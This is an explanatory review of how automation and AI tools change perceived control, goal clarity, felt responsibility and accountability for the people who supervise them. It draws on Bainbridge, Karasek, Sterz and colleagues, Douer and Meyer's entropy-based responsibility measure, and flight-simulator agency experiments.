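# How AI tools change control, goal clarity and responsibility for the operators and engineers who supervise them

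## What it means to supervise an automated system

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and corrects or stops it when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Pilots of modern aircraft and operators in power stations and chemical plants work this way, as do many engineers now that AI systems write software and recommend decisions. The supervisor is often the person who used to do the task. The change in role can affect how much control they feel they have, how clearly they know what they are meant to achieve, how responsible they feel for the result, and how far they have to answer for it.

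### From doing the task to supervising it

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compared an operator's dealings with automated subsystems to a manager's dealings with subordinates, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the subordinates, the less the manager needs to get involved. In the strict sense, the operator sets initial conditions for a computer and adjusts it now and then, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing the process, acting on it and sensing again without waiting for the operator. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that works out detailed commands from a general instruction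 without checking their effect. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of system is running, because everything they see and do passes through the computer.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the person's remaining work as a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when the automatic controller needs overriding, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting happen at very short intervals, while the lessons feed back into planning only at long ones. The work becomes intermittent and depends more on thinking than on manual and visual skill. In *Automation*, an undated note, Sheridan counts diagnosing problems as a sixth function. He also provides a list, without supporting data, of what he calls alienation in automated work, which includes loss of worker control, the user's sense of not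 being productive, and the abandonment of responsibility.

Process plants went through this change early. Nimmo (2007), in *What is a supervisory system?*, described the start-up of a continuous polymer process, during which the controllers' setpoints (target values) must change as the material changes. Operators used to adjust the setpoints by hand, and often overcompensated and disturbed the process further. In the early 1970s, computers began to make these adjustments instead.

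Suppose an operator at a polymer plant gets a tool that recommends settings every few minutes, and no setting changes until she accepts the recommendation. Suppose also that a software engineer who used to write code himself now gives tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that uses tools to plan and make software changes by itself. He approves each change before it goes into the product. Both people are invented, and real workplaces will divide the work differently.

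| | Plant operator, before | Plant operator, with the tool | Software engineer, before | Software engineer, with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Managers set output and quality targets; the operator balances them during the shift | Managers set the targets; the people who configured the tool chose the balance | A product manager describes the feature; the engineer works out the details | A product manager describes the feature; the engineer writes the task; the agent fills in what the task leaves open |
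| Who acts | The operator changes the settings | The tool works out the settings; the operator accepts them | The engineer writes and tests the code | The agent writes and tests the code; the engineer approves it |
| Who can stop the action | The operator | The operator, by rejecting a recommendation | The engineer, or a colleague who reviews the code | The engineer, by interrupting the agent or refusing the change |
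| Who answers for the result | The operator to the shift manager; the company to regulators and customers | The same people | The engineer to his team; the company to customers | The same people |

In both jobs, software now takes most of the actions, but the same people are still responsible for the result. The change in goals is less obvious. The operator used to balance output against quality herself, hour by hour. Now someone in another department has set that balance in advance, and she may never have seen the figures behind it. The engineer has some additional goal-setting to do, because the agent will make its own choice about anything he leaves vague.

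A coding agent fits even Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, although they had vehicles, process plants and robots in mind. On one general authorisation, it edits the code, runs the tests, reads the results and edits again. The comparison with staff arguably suits it better than it suited the machines of 1984, since the engineer instructs it in ordinary language and the instruction needs interpreting. The engineer may therefore be less sure of the agent's goal than the overseer of a setpoint controller, who knows which value it is set to hold.

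### Perceived control

Perceived control is how much influence a person believes they have over their work and its results, while actual control is how much they have. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of this distinction by the psychologist Ulich, who separated the choices open to a worker from the choices the worker perceives. Perceived and actual control both differ from formal authority, which is a worker's right, granted by the employer, to make decisions. The plant operator may have written authority to reject any recommendation but little actual control, because she has only ninety seconds and one screen of data with which to judge it.

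She may not notice the difference. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) point out in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that people who work with automated systems often have an illusory feeling of control. Designers may even have a reason to induce this illusion, since an operator who feels in control stays engaged with the task. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that doing so raises an ethical problem.

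Surveys measure job control, meaning a person's perceived say over tasks, methods, pace and decisions across the whole job. The General Nordic Questionnaire for Psychological and Social Factors at Work (QPSNordic) includes questions such as "Can you influence decisions that are important for your work?" and "Can you yourself determine your pace of work?" *Psychological and Social Work Factors as Predictors of Mental Distress* treats these as separate scales, one for decisions about tasks, coworkers and clients, the other for time, pace and breaks. *"Blue flags", development of a short clinical questionnaire* presents a shorter clinical questionnaire with a single statement on control, "I have control in my work situation". None of these items mentions a machine, so an operator who can choose her breaks and influence staffing could score well even if she accepts every setting the tool proposes.

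Laboratory researchers study the sense of agency, the moment-to-moment feeling of causing an action and its effect. In a flight-simulator experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, participants rated their causal involvement in a manoeuvre to avoid a conflict, on a scale from none to high. Such a rating concerns one action, whereas a job-control score concerns a person's whole job, so a finding about one measure can't be assumed to hold for the other. The software engineer could report high job control, because he picks his projects and his hours, but hardly any sense of agency over the function that the agent has just written.

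### Goal clarity

Goal clarity is how well a person knows what result their work should produce and how others will judge it. The closest survey measure is role clarity. QPSNordic respondents answer "Are there clearly defined goals for your work?" and "Do you know exactly what is required of you at work?" The role-clarity scale in the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) is broader. One item covers clear objectives, but others cover whether respondents know which areas are their responsibility and how much say they have. If the average falls after a new tool arrives, the average alone does not show which of these became less clear.

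Unclear goals also differ from conflicting ones. *I'm too old for this!*, a study of job characteristics and staff turnover in Norway, defines role ambiguity as not knowing what others expect or what the job involves, and role conflict as facing incompatible expectations. If the plant operator's manager wants her to follow the tool's energy-saving settings and keep every batch within specification, she may understand both demands but be unable to meet them together.

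Supervision also makes goal clarity harder to measure, because an overseer has one goal for the work and another for overseeing it. A software engineer may know exactly what a feature should do, but may not have been told how long to spend on a change that looks fine or how many of the agent's mistakes it is acceptable to miss. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. They adapted the same questionnaire items once for the tutoring job and once for the oversight task, including a statement about having "clear planned goals and objectives". Most surveys cover only the job as a whole, so an overseer with clear production goals and unclear oversight goals will appear to have moderately clear goals.

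### Felt responsibility and accountability

Felt responsibility is a person's judgement that they are answerable for an outcome. In Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model, which Niehaus and colleagues summarise, job features such as autonomy and feedback lead workers to feel responsible for their results. If the model is right, a tool that takes away an operator's discretion should weaken that feeling, even if her job description stays the same.

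People are accountable for an outcome when an employer, regulator or court requires them to explain it and bear its consequences, however responsible they feel. Legal liability is the part of accountability that a court can enforce through damages or punishment. After a spoiled batch, the plant operator may have to answer to the shift manager, while only the company is liable to the customer.

Felt responsibility is also distinct from the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues consider a reliable sense of agency essential for attributing causal, moral and legal responsibility, and the two probably occur together in most manual work. But an engineer who approved a faulty change can be quite sure that he did not write the fault and still feel that catching it was his responsibility.

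Responsibility has the weakest survey tools of the three constructs. NFA, the Danish working-environment research centre, removed the question "Do you have a responsible job?" from the cognitive-demands scale when it built the second version of COPSOQ. Answers were heavily skewed and correlated poorly with the rest of the scale. The item also showed differential item functioning, meaning that groups of respondents answered it differently for reasons unrelated to what the scale measures, and it seemed to pick up management responsibility, which it was not meant to measure. The role-clarity item about knowing one's areas of responsibility is not a substitute, because a person can know their duties without feeling responsible for the outcome. A researcher can instead ask directly, for example "How responsible do you feel for this batch?", with answers from "not at all" to "fully". Studying accountability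 requires different sources, such as job descriptions, contracts, investigation reports and statutes.

### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe an overseer as a "human in the loop", but the phrase could cover both someone labelling photographs and someone authorising a missile strike. It has at least three origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used to train the model further.

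In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to sort these cases by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override that output, or change the process itself. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

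A plant operator who must accept each recommendation before it takes effect is in the loop. If a manager changes one option so that recommendations take effect after sixty seconds unless she rejects them, she is on the loop. Her screen looks nearly the same, but if she is called to the telephone, the plant's settings will change without her. Baum and Laux consider this move from approval to a limited time for veto a change in kind, though they note that a standard scale of automation levels treats it as one more step in machine authority.

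A person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. A person on the loop who watches and decides not to intervene makes no causal difference to that output, although they would have corrected a faulty one. If they do intervene, they become necessary to the resulting output. Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The software engineer is in the loop for adding code to the product, since nothing goes in without his approval. He is on the loop for the agent's earlier work, when it edits files and runs tests unless he interrupts.

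Baum and Laux divide oversight from on the loop by timing:

- In synchronous oversight the person can intervene before an output takes effect, as when the operator watches settings come up and vetoes one. A batch of decisions held back for evening review still qualifies, because the delay matters less than whether correction can come in time.
- In asynchronous oversight the person reviews results afterwards and corrects how the system will behave in future. The operator's colleague who reads last week's log and retunes the tool works this way.
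- In anticipatory oversight the person sets limits before the system runs, and revises them in the light of what it does. The engineer might bar the agent from the payment code, then widen or tighten that rule each month.

These arrangements probably feel different to work in. Faas and colleagues expect synchronous oversight to give overseers direct control over outputs but little say over when they work, since the system sets the pace. Asynchronous and anticipatory oversight relieve that pressure but make it harder for overseers to see whether their interventions had any effect. This is largely conjecture for now, because Faas and colleagues studied tutors who worked asynchronously and know of no empirical research on the anticipatory form.

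Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but doesn't meet that standard, although in everyday use the term covers anyone assigned to the job. An engineer who approves an agent's changes is both part of the process and its critic, and Baum and Laux warn that the first role can compromise the distance the second needs. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the person's judgement disagrees with outside benchmarks.

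Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the person reaches a judgement. In a complementary arrangement, the person could form the same judgement without the system, while in a hybrid one the judgement depends on the system's own representations. An operator who ran the reactor by hand for ten years can compare a recommendation with her own sense of the process. A newcomer who learned what a normal run looks like from the tool has less to compare it with, although both have the same button and the same authority. Baum and Laux also cite Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with harder work and less practice at it. Their taxonomy is a conceptual proposal, untested by experiment. It can identify the overseer's causal position, but finding out how much control or responsibility the overseer feels there requires asking people or watching them.

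### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on control, goal clarity and responsibility comes from theory, laboratory experiments, employee surveys, workplace trials, field observation, interviews, accident reports, and the rules that lawmakers and industry bodies write. Experiments can isolate a feeling over a few minutes, usually with little at stake. Surveys cover thousands of employees but measure the job as a whole. Accident reports record who was held accountable, but seldom what the operator felt beforehand. Few studies measure control, goal clarity and felt responsibility in the same people. In *The Effect of Organizational Changes on the Psychosocial Work Environment*, Fløvik and colleagues (2019) surveyed 12,652 employees at the outset about job control, role clarity and role conflict, but none of their eleven work factors was felt responsibility, and the changes they studied were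 reorganisations, downsizing, layoffs, closures and outsourcing. Faas and colleagues asked eight participants in a real AI oversight task about autonomy and clear goals, but not about felt responsibility.

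## Theories of why control and responsibility come apart

Plant operators and software engineers are still responsible for work that software now mostly does. Theorists disagree about why such jobs go wrong. The disagreement matters to employers because the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, more training won't help an operator who has no time to act, nor will a better tool if her manager has never told her what to check.

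### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem through the tasks and skills that remain after automation. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection with little support. Usually the operator has to monitor whether the automatic control is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

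Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that monitoring does not maintain. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas inexperienced operators make the output swing above and below the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

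The operator also usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than on a normal day. Before she can act, she has to work out what state the plant is in. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, much longer than the ninety seconds available to the plant operator described earlier.

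Monitoring is hard for other reasons. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. In a batch process, where the correct values change over time, the operator also needs training or special displays to know what the values should be at any given moment.

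Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. The employer installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and if the employer automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what the operator should base that judgement on. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to develop or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

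If her argument is right, operators who only monitor will get worse at taking over, and regular practice will slow the decline. She suggested that operators spend a short part of each shift in manual control, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators intervene least. A researcher could test the effect of practice by giving two groups the same authority and the same tool, letting only one group practise, and comparing how they handle a failure.

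*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper with no new data. It cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and a greater feeling of achievement. Good automation could make a process controllable, as could manual control, so automation need not leave operators feeling powerless. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

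*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies the argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. Some parts probably apply to engineers better than others. Engineers have new code to read all day, so the finding about quiet displays has little to do with them. But they do lose practice at writing code, and they can't check changes that arrive faster than they can read them. Bainbridge's remedy for the second problem was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient. Employers who bought agents for their speed may not want to slow them down.

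### Demands, control and expectations

Robert Karasek's 1979 job-demand-control model describes how low control affects workers, whatever its cause. As Niehaus and colleagues summarise it, strain depends on a job's demands and its decision latitude, meaning variety in the tasks and authority over decisions. A job with high demands is stressful if latitude is low and active if latitude is high. Karasek considered active jobs the most desirable. A job low in both demands and latitude is passive, and he expected the abilities of people in such jobs to decline. A job with low demands and high latitude is quiet, which does no harm but adds little to a person's competence.

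The plant operator's tool could move her from one type of job to another within a single shift. Her job may be passive while the recommendations look sensible, then stressful when alarms sound and she has ninety seconds to judge each new setting. If the tool took over the tedious corrections and gave her more say in planning the shift, her job could stay active. The model predicts the most strain where a tool removes latitude and leaves demands high. Surveys can test this if they measure latitude and demands before and after the tool is introduced.

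Niehaus and colleagues caution that most models of this kind, like the job-control surveys, cover whole jobs and may miss a change confined to one task. Karasek's two dimensions also leave out responsibility. A passive job in which an operator may have to answer for an explosion is surely different from an equally passive job with nothing at stake.

In the later job demands-resources model of Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues, control is one resource among several, including social support and task variety. In this model, workers become ill when demands accumulate and resources are insufficient, so supportive colleagues could partly make up for lost control. Demerouti has argued that automation can become a resource if it helps with complex decisions, takes over heavy or repetitive work and leaves the worker free to decide.

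Role theory focuses on what other people expect of a worker rather than on the tasks. If those expectations are part of the job, an employer who changes the tasks without restating the expectations leaves the worker with an ambiguous role. The theory predicts that explaining the oversight task will increase role clarity even if the tool stays the same, but that explanation alone will not resolve conflicting expectations.

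Role ambiguity was evident in workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held with psychologists and computer scientists for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had twenty minutes to check whether the grading of 82 answers was valid, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks was one of four requirements that emerged from their discussions. Part of the ambiguity came from the exercise, because the organisers had asked participants to think of different ways to do the job, but managers may unintentionally give overseers equally open instructions.

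*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a role conflict in which a human-resources manager uses an AI system to choose candidates for interview and must also correct its unfairness. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who appear less suitable, the two duties conflict. Giving the fairness check to someone else would probably help more than clearer instructions.

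### Job design as a choice

*Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2022) explains automation's effects on jobs mainly through work design, whereas Bainbridge's argument can give the impression that automation inevitably produces bad jobs. Sharon Parker's 2019 paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) defines work design as the nature and organisation of tasks, activities, responsibilities and relationships within a job. When a tool is installed, someone still has to decide who may change its targets, how long a person gets for each decision and whether operators keep some manual work.

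If Parker and Grote are right, the same tool should have different effects in different workplaces. Two polymer plants might buy the recommendation tool, for example. At one, operators meet its developers each month and can change the balance between output and quality. At the other, they may only accept or reject its recommendations. Job control should differ between the plants although the software is identical. A workplace trial could test this more convincingly than a survey, by giving comparable teams the same tool but different job designs.

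Employers' choices about job design have limits. If a failure spreads so fast that a computer must act within a few seconds, a person cannot check its action first, however duties are arranged. Bainbridge's point about unverifiable decisions also still applies if a redesign leaves the same person approving the same fast decisions. Parker and Grote's argument is strongest when employers consider job design before they buy a tool, while they can still choose one that works at a pace people can follow. After the purchase, a manager can give the operator more time or an extra colleague, but may be unable to change what the tool displays.

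### Accountability that matches control

Gudela Grote has also argued that accountability should match control, so that organisations hold people to account for what they can influence. No experiment can prove this principle, because it concerns how employers ought to behave, but researchers can test the factual claim behind it, that mismatches between accountability and control occur and do harm.

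*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes several ways a person's control and responsibility can become mismatched. In a "responsibility-authority double bind", an employer assigns someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. A person may also have the authority but be unable to use it because the system is opaque. Or she may be free to override every decision but have little effect on results because the automation is so accurate that she rarely has reason to intervene. In each case, a court or employer could hold her fully accountable for harm she could hardly have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

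Sterz and colleagues expect more accountability to both help and hinder such a person. People who feel they must explain themselves may pay closer attention and learn more about the system. But if they have to file a report after every override, and doubt that they could justify one, they may accept the system's output even when they suspect it is wrong. The plant operator would then have the same button as before but be less willing to press it. An employer could check for this effect by requiring reports on accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones and seeing whether the number of overrides changes.

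An employer can match accountability to control by giving the operator more time, information and authority, or by moving part of the accountability to the people who configured the tool. But if everyone in the chain had only a little control, strict matching could leave nobody answerable for a serious accident. Employers could also use the principle to justify taking decisions away from operators, which restores the match by reducing both control and accountability. The principle therefore works better as a test of a particular job than as a complete theory of who should answer for what.

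### What an effective overseer needs

A more exact account of "enough control" comes from Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the risk, she knows about it, she is able to carry it out, and she wants to. They turn these requirements into four conditions:

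- Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that is not connected to anything gives a person only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. It need not be complete.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
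- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, in this case to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

They argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. Effective oversight therefore consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Several people can meet the conditions for the same risk, so an overseer can share responsibility with the company that deployed the system.

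This account describes precisely how responsibility and accountability separate. If the plant operator's screen doesn't show the one measurement that would reveal a bad recommendation, she lacks epistemic access and is not morally responsible for letting it through, but her employer can still discipline her for it. The account also predicts that removing any one condition will make oversight worse, even if the other three are fully met. People's feelings may follow the same pattern. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

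Taken literally, the definition excuses people too easily. An operator who skipped her training would lack knowledge, so it seems she would not be responsible. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she was responsible for the earlier decision to skip it, because she knew what she was doing then and could have done otherwise. That answer seems right, but it means an investigator has to examine the months before an accident as well as the minutes just before it.

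The theory is also difficult to test because Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" vague. They do so deliberately, since overseeing a factory robot requires different powers from overseeing university admissions. But after a failure, anyone can claim that the overseer's knowledge must have been insufficient. A fair test would have to set the required level in advance, for example by specifying which faults an operator must be able to recognise and how quickly. They acknowledge that some of the links they draw between working conditions and the four requirements still need considerable empirical research.

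### Measuring the overseer's share of the outcome

Sterz and colleagues ask what an overseer is able to do. Douer and Meyer ask how much her choices add to the result. They call this comparative causal responsibility and distinguish it from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. To measure it, they use entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. For an action Z whose possible values z have probabilities p(z), it is

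H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of one bit. An action that is certain has an entropy of zero. If A is the automation's output (Y in Douer and Meyer's notation) and Z is the final action, the person's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|A) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automation's output is known, so the ratio is the share of uncertainty that the automation does not explain. The full formula takes into account everything the automation measured, inferred and selected. The shorter version here applies when the automation presents a classification or recommendation and the person makes the final choice.

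Suppose the plant operator's tool recommends raising the temperature half the time and holding it the other half. She departs from the advice in 10% of cases, equally often for both recommendations. The two final actions are then also equally likely, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90% chance that she follows it and a 10% chance that she does the other thing:

H(Z|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

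If she departs from the advice in 10% of cases, her score is about 0.47. At 1% it is about 0.08, and if she never departs from the advice it is zero. The score is therefore not the percentage of decisions in which she disagrees. It reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%, where the recommendation doesn't help predict what she will do. If she always did the opposite of the advice, the score would fall back to zero, because the recommendation would again predict her action perfectly.

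Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person who has some independent information. The person's calculated responsibility depended heavily on the sensitivity of the person and of the automation, meaning how well each could tell targets from non-targets. It was below 20% when the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when the automation was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, it was 40% to 60% if both sensitivities were high and 60% to 80% if both were low. The second range is higher because a person has less reason to rely on poor automation.

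The person's responsibility score was higher when her values differed from those of the automation's designers. In one case, the automation was three times as sensitive as the person. Her responsibility was under 10% when both needed similar evidence before calling something a target, but rose to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. Someone who considers a false alarm much worse than the designers did has good reason to ignore even very accurate advice.

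All these figures are calculations for an ideal decision-maker. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) followed them with laboratory tests. The calculations predict that better automation will shrink the overseer's contribution even though her formal authority stays the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes meaningfully to the outcome.

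Douer and Meyer also found that being in the loop and being on the loop can give the same score, since the person has the final word in both. This is compatible with Baum and Laux's view that the two differ in kind. The difference matters only when the operator does not respond before the deadline, and Douer and Meyer's model does not include time.

There is an obvious objection. An operator who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would score 1, the highest possible responsibility, although her choices would be worthless. Three of Douer and Meyer's assumptions bear on this:

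- The general model contains no internal noise, so it attributes all the variation that the automation leaves unexplained to the person. It does not ask whether that variation came from knowledge, carelessness or chance.
- The weapon calculations assume a rational person who knows how reliable the automation is and makes the best use of all the information. This rules out coin-tossing, but the general formula doesn't require it.
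- The system must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. An operator who is still learning to trust the tool, or who is tired by the end of a shift, does not fit a single score.

In data from a real control room, a high score could come from an expert operator or an erratic one. To tell the two apart, whoever uses the measure also needs to know whether the operator got better results by departing from the advice.

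*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly addresses the objection with a separate score for how reasonable a single past action was. The score compares the expected benefit of the chosen action with that of the best available action, given what the person knew at the time. It is 1 for the best action and falls exponentially as the shortfall in expected benefit grows, so an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. Over many decisions, an operator who disobeyed at random would often score low. However, the size of a unit is debatable, and multiplying all the benefits by ten would change the scores even though the facts were the same.

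Douer and Meyer open with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. They ask whether ignoring a warning should always have that consequence, given how many false alarms such systems produce. A reasonableness score would account for the false alarms.

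A second weakness would remain even if operators were perfectly rational. Suppose the plant operator forms her own view of every recommendation and finds each time that the tool is right. Her score is zero, because everything she and the tool agree on is counted as the automation's contribution. Yet she meets all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and would have stopped a bad recommendation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an overseer neglected her duty. It is better evidence about the job, because an employer who finds that a whole team scores near zero can ask what purpose the approvals serve.

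### What each theory predicts

The table applies each theory to a person who moves from doing a task to supervising a tool. Some entries extend a theory to questions its authors did not discuss.

| Theory | Control | Goal clarity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge: lost practice | The ability to take over declines unless the overseer practises | Overseers cannot tell correct from faulty behaviour without training or suitable displays | Stays high while the ability to meet it declines |
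| Karasek: demands and control | Falls if the tool takes over decisions; strain is greatest where demands stay high | No direct prediction | No direct prediction |
| Role theory | No direct prediction | Falls if nobody explains the new duties; explanation does not resolve conflicting ones | Felt responsibility weakens where people do not know which outcomes are theirs |
| Parker and Grote: job design | Differs between workplaces that use the same tool | Depends on whether the employer defines the oversight task | Depends on how the employer divides duties and authority |
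| Grote: matching | Overseers answer for more than they can influence unless the employer corrects it | No direct prediction | Accountability beyond control causes strain or defensive decisions |
| Sterz and colleagues: four conditions | Oversight fails without real power to intervene, even if the overseer is willing and informed | Overseers need to know which risks to look for and what to do about them | Moral responsibility lapses if power, knowledge or self-control is missing; accountability may remain |
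| Douer and Meyer: share of the outcome | Influence on results shrinks as the tool improves, with authority unchanged | No direct prediction | Causal responsibility falls towards zero; legal liability may not |

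## Experiments on operators' feeling of control

Douer and Meyer calculated that an overseer's share of the outcome shrinks as the automation improves, but overseers may not feel this change. Psychologists have tested whether they do by automating simple tasks in stages and measuring participants' sense of agency at each stage. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) describes the balance between computer assistance and felt control as especially important where a supervisor has to answer for the system's failures.

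### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, often on a seven-point scale. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. A steady decline in ratings across automation levels may therefore partly reflect participants' awareness that the levels were different.

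Researchers can measure the feeling of control indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. In some trials, they press a key when they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In others, they hear a tone and report where the hand was when it sounded. In the main trials, the key press causes a tone a quarter of a second later, and participants report the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each occurs alone. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary, so researchers treat it as a sign of agency.

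In a simpler version, participants estimate the length of the gap. In both versions, people find it harder to slant their answers than with a rating. But time estimates vary a lot, so researchers need many trials and cannot measure how someone felt about a single action.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the flight-simulator experiment mentioned earlier, which used both methods. The researchers believed it was the first study of agency in a complex applied setting. Their thirteen participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying.

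Each participant watched an aircraft follow a set route on a screen. After a short, unpredictable time, another aircraft, marked with a red circle, appeared in its path. The participant or the system then had to choose, set and engage a new heading to avoid it. A green light and a sound confirmed that the command was active. After a delay, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the delay's length. The delay was always 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, although the researchers had told participants to expect anything from 1 to 2,999.

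The system detected every conflict automatically. The remaining steps depended on the automation level:

| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Sets it with the scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Participant |
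| Full automation | System | System | System |

Participants completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step that the system took over, participants gave longer time estimates and lower ratings, and all automation levels differed significantly from one another. The effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Partial eta squared is the share of variation due to automation level after setting aside other sources in the analysis. Within individuals, longer time estimates were strongly associated with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84.

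At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and judged the same time gap. But their estimates were longer when the system had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also set the heading. Their feeling of control over the result evidently depended on what they had done before the final press. This is discouraging for jobs in which people mainly approve what software has prepared.

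The experiment was small, and each participant gave only one rating per level, so each participant's correlation is based on only four points. At full automation there was no button press, so participants had to judge the gap from the green light instead. The effect on time estimates was absent at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that varies with the task, but they did not test this separately.

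### Gradual decline or sudden loss

People's feeling of control followed a different pattern when they acted continuously. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked participants to use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, for example, a cursor that would otherwise have been ten millimetres off target appeared one millimetre off.

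In the first of two experiments, each with thirty people, participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings of control at 66% did not differ significantly from those for unaided control, and neither did ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% in the second experiment. Ratings of control were lower at 95%, and lower still when the joystick had no effect. Participants rated their own performance well above the unaided level throughout. They seem to have taken credit for the computer's help until the cursor no longer moved as they expected from their hand movements.

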